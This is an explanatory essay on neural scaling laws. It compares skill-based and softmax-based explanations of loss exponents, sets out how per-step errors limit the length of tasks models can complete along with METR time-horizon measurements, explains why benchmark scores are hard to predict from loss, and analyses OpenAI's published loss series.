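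If the skill-based explanation is right, a model can gain many skills while its loss falls only slowly. With α at 0.348, the re-fitted Chinchilla exponent for parameters, this explanation predicts that ten times the compute reduces excess loss by about 29% but multiplies the number of skills by 2.7. The new skills barely affect the loss because text seldom requires them. When skills are ranked from most to least often required, a skill at ten times the rank of another is required about 22 times less often.

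Loss weights each skill only by how often it helps to predict text, which is a poor guide to the skill's value. The ability to find an unusual fault in a program may help to predict only a tiny fraction of web pages, but a company might pay a great deal for it.

In the same model, the data needed to learn n skills grows as n^1.35, so each new skill takes more data than the last, and the hundredth takes nearly seven times as much as the first. This counts against accumulation, since returns would rise only if successive skills became more valuable quickly enough to make up for their rarity.

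A developer might reduce the amount of data needed by choosing which examples to train on. If the training set contained equally many examples of every skill up to the nth, the data needed would grow only in proportion to n. The data exponent would rise from 0.26 to 0.35, and halving the excess loss would take about 54 times the compute instead of 107. Finding the examples would be hard, since nobody has a list of the skills. Repeating ordinary text would not help, because a skill that appears too rarely in the text would still lack enough distinct examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this reasoning to derive a joint law in which model size and the amount of unique text together limit the number of skills.

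The optimiser, the algorithm that updates a network's parameters during training, can have a similar effect. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent parity puzzles, one ten times rarer than the other. With the Adam optimiser, the rarer puzzle took only about twice as long to learn, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. The researchers call this the domino effect. In the extreme case, a network learns skills one after another and spends equal time on each, which raises the exponent for training steps from α/(α+1) to α. When the team trained networks on many puzzles with the best settings of Adam, the exponents tended to fall between these two values. The training method can therefore affect the slope even if the data determines which skills there are to learn.

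### Exponents that come from the training mechanism

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models all have the same exponents, whatever text they train on. They borrow the term "universality" from physics, where very different systems can share the same exponents because the microscopic details do not matter. Their formula for loss is

L = L₀ + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

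L₀ is the irreducible loss. The training time τ is the number of steps weighted by the learning rate, m is the network's width and ℓ is its number of layers. The exponents are fixed, while the three coefficients can vary with the data and the design.

The exponent of 1/3 comes from the last step of prediction. A language model gives every possible token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by making each token's probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. The next token is often fairly predictable, so the model has to score one token well above the others to give it most of the probability. Let β be the typical spread of the scores.

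Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, analysed a single-layer network whose scores are already in the right proportions and only need to grow. Its excess loss is proportional to 1/β. Most of this loss comes from near-ties, in which the best token barely outscores another, and doubling the spread halves the share of inputs that are near-ties. Training increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/β². The rest is calculus:

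dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β², so β³ ∝ τ and excess loss ∝ 1/β ∝ τ^(−1/3)

As the predictions get sharper, the training signal for sharpening them weakens, and each halving of this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. The derivation requires peaked probabilities, but it doesn't require the data to follow a power law.

The other two terms depend on the network's width and depth. Models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the concepts share directions and interfere with one another. For random directions in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/m. The depth term comes from assuming that many layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, so that the error falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.

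A model with width m and depth ℓ has roughly 12m²ℓ parameters. At the best shape, width and depth grow together, so both are proportional to the cube root of the parameter count, and the parameter exponent is also 1/3. When training uses each piece of text once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the data exponent is 1/3 too. The compute exponent is then 1/6, so halving the excess loss takes 2^6 = 64 times as much compute.

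### How well the fixed exponents fit

The evidence for the time exponent is fairly good. In the toy network, loss followed a power law with an exponent close to 1/3 when the target probabilities were peaked, and fell faster when they were flat. Liu and Gore then examined Pythia models at different points in training. After they subtracted a fitted constant for each model, the later parts of the loss curves overlapped, with a slope near 1/3. When they let the exponent vary for four of the models, they found values between 0.31 and 0.37. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to attention, the step in which a transformer uses softmax to weight earlier tokens.

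Partway through Pythia's training, the scores stopped spreading out but the loss kept falling at the same rate, which doesn't fit the simple derivation. The team thinks the parameters were changing direction by then instead of growing, and they saw similar behaviour in the toy network. But the equations they solved don't explain why that should also produce an exponent of 1/3.

The evidence for the width term is less secure. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which introduced it, also finds that the exponent can depend on how often concepts occur if poorly represented concepts dominate the loss, so the data would again affect the slope. According to a later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the fitted width exponent in open language models is 0.91 ± 0.04, but the supporting measurements do not identify what causes the loss to scale across the whole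 network.

The re-fitted Chinchilla law favours fixed exponents of 1/3 over the basic skill model. Its exponents, 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, both lie within two standard errors of 1/3. Given the parameter exponent of 0.348, the skill model predicts a data exponent of 0.258, about five standard errors too low. The original 2022 fit, since corrected, favoured the skill model because its data exponent of 0.285 was nearer to that model's prediction than to 1/3. Liu and Gore left out runs with too little training data, and in any such fit the floor can partly compensate for a wrong exponent.

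Both theories may be right about different stages of training. Liu and Gore note that a theory based on the statistics of language predicts data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, which agrees with early training, when a model's predictions are still fairly flat and softmax is less of a bottleneck. The exponent moves towards 1/3 as predictions sharpen.

### What could still improve

Even if the exponents are fixed, developers can lower the coefficients. With a compute exponent of 1/6, lowering the coefficient by 10% has the same effect on loss as using 1.9 times the compute. Liu and Gore expect choices about data, network design and learning rates to affect the coefficients. They cite Muon, a newer optimiser that seems to save a constant fraction of compute compared with Adam while leaving the exponent about the same. When a developer divides compute optimally, half of the excess loss in Liu and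 Gore's formula comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

The exponents are also fixed only for current kinds of network. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways to improve on the one-third law. An optimiser that was better than ordinary gradient descent at changing the direction of parameters might reduce loss faster. A model that narrowed down the next token in stages, instead of assigning probabilities to the whole vocabulary at once, might also do so. Transformers have a better slope than LSTMs, but this doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which concerns transformers.

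The two theories make different predictions about training on repeated text. Liu and Gore think the number of training steps limits pretraining more than the supply of new text does. They expect further passes over a sufficiently large and varied dataset to keep reducing the loss. In the skill model, repeating the same text soon stops adding new skills.

The one-third law also limits how much a developer can save by continuing to train an old model on similar text. Halving the training part of the loss takes eight times the total training. The old model has already done one-eighth of that, so continuing saves only 12.5% of the work compared with starting a new model, even with no forgetting. Continuing might save far more on a new task that depends on something the model has already learned, but the formula describes a single loss curve and doesn't cover such tasks.

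### The order in which a model learns

The basic skill model assumes that a network learns skills strictly in order of frequency. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) works out what happens when a network skips some. Suppose six skills account for 30, 25, 20, 15, 6 and 4% of the removable loss, and a model can learn only three. If it learns the first, second and sixth, 41% of the removable loss remains. If it learns the first, third and fourth, 35% remains, even though it skipped the second most valuable skill.

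Wang calls the unbroken run of learned skills at the top of the list the completed prefix. If the value of the jth skill falls as j^(−b), and the prefix grows as the number of learned skills to the power ρ, the loss exponent must lie between ρ(b − 1) and the smaller of b − 1 and ρb. With b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, the exponent can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.40. To halve its excess loss, a model must learn about 100 times as many skills if the exponent is 0.15, but fewer than six times as many if it is 0.40. Two training methods could therefore have very different loss exponents even if the list of skills is the same and the completed prefix grows at the same rate.

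The best possible exponent in this framework is b − 1, which a network achieves by learning skills in order of value. Every skill takes up one place whatever the model already knows, so a prerequisite can delay a valuable skill but can't reduce the room it takes up. Wang's result therefore shows how the order of learning can worsen the slope, but it can't show capability accumulating.

Wang also looked for signs of prerequisites in real models, using data from *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which tracked when language models learned simple tasks and composite tasks built from them. The reanalysis covered four training histories, 29 tasks and 46 links between a composite task and one of its components. Wang measured how consistent the learning order of each pair of tasks was across models. The order initially looked more consistent for linked pairs than for unrelated pairs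 of simple tasks. But composite tasks also tend to be harder, which could produce the same pattern.

Wang therefore held each composite fixed and compared its own components with other simple tasks, which removed most of the difference. In the main set of tasks, linked pairs had an advantage of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 when measured by the whole learning curve, and a disadvantage of 0.07 when measured by the steepest improvement. Both resampling ranges included zero. The four histories also differed in model size, training method and evaluation, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause. They also concern the order of learning, and a component could reduce the training a composite needs without making that order more consistent. Wang proposes testing the framework directly in a small network whose skills researchers can observe.

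### When one skill makes another cheaper

In several models where skills depend on one another, learning one skill makes another easier to learn, sometimes enormously so. *The staircase property* (2021) compares functions that are a sum of terms building on each other, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, with functions that consist of the last term alone. Networks learned the sum by starting with the simple terms and working up, but in the same set-up they made no real progress on the last term by itself.

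*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) quantifies the difference. If the function depends on four of d inputs, the network needs roughly d training steps to learn the sum and d³ to learn the last term alone. With 100 inputs, that is about a hundred steps for the sum and a million for the last term, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a similar effect with parity puzzles. They used four simple puzzles with four positions each, which served as prerequisites for a composite puzzle covering all sixteen. When they trained networks on the composite alone, none of 40 learned it within two billion examples. When they trained on all five puzzles, 27 of 40 learned the composite within that limit, and those that did typically needed no more than 200 million examples.

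The networks in that experiment might simply have benefited from more varied training. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues tested a related possibility. Their network learned two small puzzles and, soon afterwards, a third that combined them. When they replaced only the third with an equally large puzzle on unrelated positions, the network took much longer to learn it, so the earlier puzzles must have helped.

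Parity puzzles exaggerate the benefit, because a large puzzle is extremely hard to learn without its parts. The paper on the 2025 experiment calls its task "fairly contrived" and points out that developers can train a self-driving car without first teaching it to read the internet. How strong the effect is for ordinary language remains uncertain.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) adds dependencies between skills to the model. The time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by its frequency. For example, a network that has learned to square a number can compute x⁸ by squaring three times, which may be much easier than learning x⁸ directly. The paper describes a hierarchy with a few basic skills at the bottom and a growing number of rarer, specialised ones above.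 If the frequency of skills falls fast enough as their number grows, excess loss still follows a power law, proportional to n^(−α).

Neural networks do not always build complex skills from simpler ones, even when they could. In a small experiment with logical tasks, Minniti and colleagues varied how often a complex task appeared relative to the simpler task it was built on. The network learned the simpler task first when the two were almost equally common, but usually learned the complex task first, apparently by a shortcut, when that task was five times as common. Accumulation may therefore depend on the mix of training data as well as on whether one skill can build on another.

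Such savings could make the slope steeper, as a small extension of the basic model shows. Suppose earlier skills reduce the difficulty of the kth skill in proportion to k^(−h). The data needed for n skills then grows as n^(α+1−h), and the data exponent becomes α/(α+1−h). If h is 0.3, difficulty falls by about 19% each time the number of skills doubles, and the data exponent rises from 0.26 to 0.33. But each new skill still takes slightly more data than the last, because its rarity outweighs the help from earlier skills. The data needed for each new skill falls only if h is greater than α.

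The table compares these explanations with the re-fitted Chinchilla law. The three rows for skills use a parameter exponent of 0.348.

| Explanation | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent skills, learning time inversely proportional to frequency | 0.26 | 0.148 | × 107 |
| Independent skills, equal time for each | 0.35 | 0.174 | × 54 |
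| Earlier skills make later ones easier, h = 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.170 | × 59 |
| Fixed exponents (softmax, width and depth) | 0.33 | 0.167 | × 64 |
| Re-fitted Chinchilla law | 0.37 | 0.178 | × 49 |

Only the first explanation clearly conflicts with the fit. The other three predict exponents too similar for a loss curve to distinguish, although their implications are very different. An exponent near 1/3 could mean that skills build on one another, that the optimiser compensates for their rarity, or that softmax determines how fast loss falls, regardless of skills. To tell these apart, researchers have to change one cause at a time, for instance by removing a skill's prerequisites from the training data and measuring how much longer a language model takes to learn it.

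## Whether slow gains in loss mean slow gains in capability

Most work takes many steps. A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes per step may be able to finish much longer jobs, so its usefulness could grow quickly while its loss barely falls. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a formula and test part of it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

### How errors add up over a long task

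Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, its errors are independent of one another, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. The length H that it completes half the time satisfies p^H = 0.5, and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

For a success rate other than 50%, that rate replaces 0.5.

| Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
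|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Critics of language models have used this arithmetic to argue that the models cannot complete long tasks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. A chart of single-step accuracy would show progress levelling off just as the model became able to finish much longer tasks. They argue that if a model's value depends on the length of the tasks it can finish, further spending on compute might be worth the cost.

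The effect looks less dramatic when measured against the error rate. When p is close to 1, H is approximately 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the task length. Task length seems to rise steeply only when plotted against accuracy, because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and its last few gains have to be small.

### What more compute does to task length

The formula doesn't include the compute needed to reduce errors. If the error rate per step falls as compute to the power −q, task length grows as compute to the power q. If errors fall in proportion to excess loss, as Arora and Goyal assumed in their theory of skills, q is 0.178 on the re-fitted Chinchilla law. A model with 99% step accuracy, which completes 69 steps half the time, would then reach 104 steps with ten times the compute and 157 with a hundred times. The second gain is larger, at 53 steps against 35, but it takes ten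 times as much additional compute. Doubling the task length takes about 49 times the compute, the same as halving the excess loss.

Sinha and colleagues point out that task length can keep doubling at regular intervals even as gains in step accuracy shrink towards zero. But each doubling requires halving the error rate, which under a power law takes the same multiple of compute every time. Task length therefore grows exponentially only as long as effective compute does too. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the estimates Ord cites, task length would double about every 19 months with an exponent of 0.178.

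Measured task lengths have doubled faster than that. METR's 50% time horizon is how long a person needs to do software tasks that a model completes half the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or 3.6-fold growth a year, and every 131 days from 2023, or 6.9-fold growth a year. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year throughout, the horizon grew as effective compute raised to the power of about 0.52 over the full period and 0.78 from 2023.

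Adjusting for better methods in a different way gives nearly the same result. The paper cites an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. Comparing the share due to compute with fourfold annual growth in training compute gives exponents of 0.50 and 0.75.

These figures are rough, because the estimates cover different periods and the newer models also reason at length before answering, which takes compute beyond the training budget. But they suggest that ten times the compute lets models complete tasks three to six times as long, compared with 1.5 times if errors fell only as fast as excess loss. Task length would still grow more slowly than compute, but much faster than the loss curve implies.

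### Testing execution alone

A model can fail at a long task because it has a bad plan, lacks necessary knowledge or makes mistakes carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the mistakes in execution, so they supplied the plan and the knowledge. Their prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn they gave the model one or more words, and it had to look up the numbers, add them to a running total and report the result.

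The researchers tested models from two open families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), giving them one word per turn and allowing no written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. By the fifteenth turn, though, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted longer and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink, although the team had at most four sizes per family and chose not to fit a scaling law. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers as separate tasks, but they struggled when they had to do both and keep track of the total.

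If the error rate were constant, a horizon of 15 turns would imply a step accuracy of about 95.5%, but the first step was nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the task went on. Models generally do worse in long conversations, so to test whether something else also contributed, the team rewrote the conversation history to make a chosen share of the totals wrong. They scored a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors.

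The team calls this self-conditioning. Pretraining teaches a model to predict likely text, and after a record full of mistakes, another mistake may be likely. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, got worse as the team added errors to it. This is the opposite of how people usually accumulate skill by repeating a task.

Thinking models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this weakness. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The team suggests that reinforcement learning may make a model aim to succeed rather than to continue the text. It may also help that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts fresh. Telling ordinary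 models to check their previous totals had mixed results.

The largest differences appeared when the team measured the longest list of words that models could add up in a single turn and get right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could not get beyond six words. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed over 100. Among the leading models of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. In a separate test, having a smaller model answer many times without reasoning and taking a majority vote helped only slightly, though it used about as many tokens as written reasoning would.

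These results are better evidence than the formula that capability can improve faster than loss. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning let models complete much longer tasks, and a pretraining loss curve doesn't measure the effect of either. Both also use compute, which the comparison of models doesn't count. Adding up a list is much simpler than real work, where a model can choose among many actions and several plans may be correct. Sinha and colleagues say success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning.

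### When the simple formula fails

If errors become more likely as a task goes on, better accuracy adds less to the length of task a model can complete. Suppose the error rate starts at 0.1% per step and rises by another 0.1 percentage points every hundred steps. The model then has a 50% chance of completing about 286 steps, compared with 693 at a constant 0.1%. Cutting the error rate tenfold at every point makes the task only 3.8 times as long, because the error rate keeps rising over the extra steps. For very long tasks, the exponent linking compute to task length falls to half of what the simple formula gives.

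Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.2% per step on half of its tasks and 1.8% on the other half. Its average is 1%, but it completes 96-step tasks half the time and 300-step tasks 28% of the time. A model with a 1% error rate on every task would complete only 69-step tasks half the time, and 300-step tasks 5% of the time. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to performance on long tasks, and reducing it can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which tasks improve.

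*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines cases where METR ran the same model on the same task several times. In 83% of these cases, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if success depended only on the model, how long the task takes humans, and luck. A model often either can do a task or can't, and making fewer random slips helps little on a task it fails every time.

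A model that corrects its own mistakes can complete longer tasks. If it notices and repairs 90% of them, only a tenth are fatal, so a model with 99% step accuracy can complete tasks as long as one with 99.9% accuracy that never corrects itself. Larger models might also be better at noticing mistakes. If the share they miss falls as compute to the power −r, task length grows as compute to the power q + r. This could partly explain why measured task lengths have grown faster than predicted from the loss exponent, though nobody has measured r.

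Overall success rates do little to distinguish between these accounts. If the error rate is constant, success falls exponentially with task length, whereas METR fits an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of task length. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies both curves to a set of mathematical programming problems and finds that they rank models in nearly the same order and give similar horizons.

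### From loss to benchmark scores

The same arithmetic helps to explain emergent abilities, which Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to in 2022. On some tasks, smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Loss had fallen smoothly throughout, so it didn't seem to help predict what a larger model would be able to do.

Part of the explanation was the way researchers scored tests. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time passes 0.1% of the questions. At 80% per digit it passes 11%, at 90% it passes 35% and at 99% it passes 90%. The model's accuracy per digit could therefore improve steadily with scale while its test score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued in 2023 that such metrics had produced many of the apparent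 jumps, and other researchers added that small tests could miss rare successes. Such a jump can still matter to someone who needs the whole number, since nine correct digits may be useless.

Some benchmarks remain hard to predict even with a smoother metric. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how the correlation between score and training compute changed at each step of the scoring, starting with the probability a model gives the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of that probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the score compared the correct answer with the other options, that share fell to about 40%. Marking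 each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

A model's score on a multiple-choice test is hard to predict from its loss because the score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 20% and the best wrong answer 10%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 40%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but chooses the wrong one. To predict its score, a researcher would also have to forecast the probability of every wrong option, which a scaling law for average loss does not provide.

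Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that in one large set of published results, only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a simple equation relating scores to loss. On the others, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. Small differences in method could change the pattern. Scores on a test of common-sense questions changed direction in one study but improved steadily in another, which used more answer choices. Some irregularities may come from looking at too narrow a range of loss. Scores on BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one study but did in another whose models covered a wider range.

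Average scores across dozens of benchmarks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks, according to work that Schaeffer and colleagues cite. A developer might therefore know roughly how much better the next model will be overall without knowing which tasks it will be able to do.

### What equal loss implies

Loss is a much better guide to capability when the models being compared were trained on the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that such models do about equally well on other tests if their training losses are similar, even when their designs differ. The choice of training data affected the relationship between training loss and test performance far more than anything else they varied.

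In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, all trained on one collection of educational web pages. They varied the models' size, training time and architecture. On each benchmark, models with the same loss had similar scores, even where scores rose and fell irregularly as loss improved. In one comparison, they placed the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, either before or after the network's main operations. Both versions followed the same curve of scores against loss.

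If this also holds for much larger models, the training data determines which capabilities come with each level of loss, and the scaling law determines how much compute it takes to reach that level. An architecture that reaches a given loss with half the compute would also reach the corresponding capabilities with half the compute. A change in architecture could then improve capability only by lowering loss. But capability can change sharply with loss. A small fall in loss might greatly improve the score on one test, leave another unchanged and lower a third.

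Loss no longer predicts capability reliably when the training data changes. Adding more code to the training text may make a model better at programming without improving its average loss. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes models trained with equal compute on different data that perform differently on tests of common sense and reasoning, and it notes that even equal validation loss doesn't guarantee equal performance. It proposes matching the loss on particular tokens to the capability a task requires. This makes sense if skills that text seldom requires contribute little to the average loss, as the skill-based theories suppose. Leading models differ in their training data and reinforcement learning, so two of them can have the same loss but different capability scores.

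### Why the scale matters

Whether returns diminish also depends on how one measures capability. The table shows a hypothetical series of models in which each tenfold increase in compute quadruples the length of the tasks a model can complete with 50% success. Task length therefore grows as compute raised to the power of about 0.6, which is within the range estimated above. The success rates assume that each model makes errors at a constant rate throughout a task.

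| Compute (first = 1) | Task length completed half the time | Doublings since the first model | Success on a one-hour task | Task length per unit of compute (first = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 4 minutes | 2 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 16 minutes | 4 | 7% | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 64 minutes | 6 | 52% | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 256 minutes | 8 | 85% | 0.026 |
| 100,000 | 1,024 minutes | 10 | 96% | 0.010 |

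The four columns describe the same models, but progress looks different in each. Measured in minutes, the gains grow with each new model. Measured in doublings, progress is constant. On the one-hour task, an ability seems to appear suddenly and then level off. Per unit of compute, returns diminish from the start.

Deciding which column shows the true pace of progress would require a scale on which each unit meant the same amount of extra capability, and no such scale exists for AI. A benchmark score can rank two models, but a rise from 40% to 50% may not be the same improvement as a rise from 80% to 90%. Combining benchmarks into an index doesn't solve this. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a particular S-shaped relation between a model's capability and its score on each test, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others while leaving the models in nearly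 the same order. Researchers also design new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the speed of progress.

Time horizons have the advantage of a real unit, but equal numbers of minutes don't represent equal amounts of ability either. If they did, each doubling of the horizon would be as great an advance as all previous progress combined. People's working times also rise steeply with difficulty, so someone who can solve a problem that takes a week is not forty times as able as someone who can only solve problems that take an hour. These differences look more reasonable on a logarithmic scale, but on that scale the exponential growth in time horizons becomes a straight line.

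Difficulty rises unevenly with task length, even on a logarithmic scale. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with time from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved steadily would seem to speed up within the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down afterwards. Their curves also predicted success on held-out tasks better than the standard method did, by all twelve measures they used.

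Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But when they estimated each system's general ability on the tasks and rescaled the results, these ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability on its tasks well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. How long a task takes humans is also a less useful measure outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it had little connection with AI success at understanding videos, and another study that found the same for a wide range of paid work.

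The measured horizon also depends on the required success rate. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR understates progress towards human level by applying the same 50% standard at every task length. People also fail more often on longer tasks. If skilled people succeeded at only 30% of two-week projects, a model that succeeded at 40% would be better than they are, but its 50% horizon would still be under two weeks. METR (2026) warned in January that its horizons at the stricter 80% standard are not fully independent of the 50% figures, because both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers.

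METR's estimates have also become less certain as models complete more of its tasks. METR reported in March 2026 that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with smaller effects on older ones. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) found that four reasonable models of growth fit the existing data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

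Longer tasks would help to separate such forecasts, but METR's longest take people only about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with human time at the same rate beyond that point. If month-long projects are only slightly harder for AI than week-long ones, horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in ability. If they are much harder, horizons could stall while models continue to improve.

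## What the published record of frontier models shows

Until late 2026, the companies that trained the leading models rarely published the models' losses, so people argued about scaling without knowing them. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted AI developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss, and offered OpenAI's numbers as a first step. Anthropic replied on 4 December with a curve for its own models.

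### OpenAI's losses

Pachocki reported losses on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, which the company keeps out of its training data. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's losses on web text because code is more predictable. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a news summary from overfeed.news, lists the levels he singled out. The second column converts each loss into perplexity.

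| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, which he expects but has not yet seen |

Very different models in this series have only slightly different losses, which fits the optimists' view that a slow fall in loss can be very valuable. But Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The series therefore gives no rule for predicting what a model with a loss of 0.69 will be able to do.

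Two days after the release, Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of 13 models, excluding an unreleased internal one. The lines meet in February 2026. The first has a slope of 0.022 a year and the second 0.156, which is 7.1 times as steep. METR has since put the ratio at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

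The ratio is so high partly because the earlier line averages one large drop and a long plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better on this measure. If GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, as in Epoch AI's data, the drop took a year, which is about half the 2026 rate. If it dates from the launch of ChatGPT that November, the drop was faster than anything in 2026. The 2026 rate looks much less extraordinary compared with that drop than with the plateau, although one step between two models is not a trend.

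The steep part is also based on few models. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, only matched GPT-4.5, so most of the fall since the plateau came after GPT-5.5.

### Dates in place of compute

A scaling law relates loss to compute, but OpenAI plotted loss against time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as proof that pretraining still works, but said he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Outsiders don't have the compute figures to make that plot. Epoch AI's database leaves the training compute of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blank and labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

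Without that axis, even a sevenfold acceleration is compatible with a fixed curve, because OpenAI may have added compute faster. The table gives rough estimates of the compute involved. It uses the compute exponent of 0.178 from the re-fitted Chinchilla law, which describes web text, and includes several loss floors because nobody knows the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. The middle column shows the increase in effective compute needed to lower loss from 0.90, roughly the level of OpenAI's main models in 2025, to 0.76. The last column shows the loss the same law predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute.

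| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed to go from 0.90 to 0.76 | Predicted loss at ten times GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | × 4.4 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | × 11 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | × 34 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | × 870 | 0.84 |

If the floor is 0.5, the whole fall takes about 11 times the effective compute. At the twelvefold yearly growth that Ord cites, one ordinary year on an unchanged curve would be enough, and the plateau would need explaining rather than the fall. If the floor is 0.7, the fall would take far more compute than any company could have added in a year, so something else must have changed.

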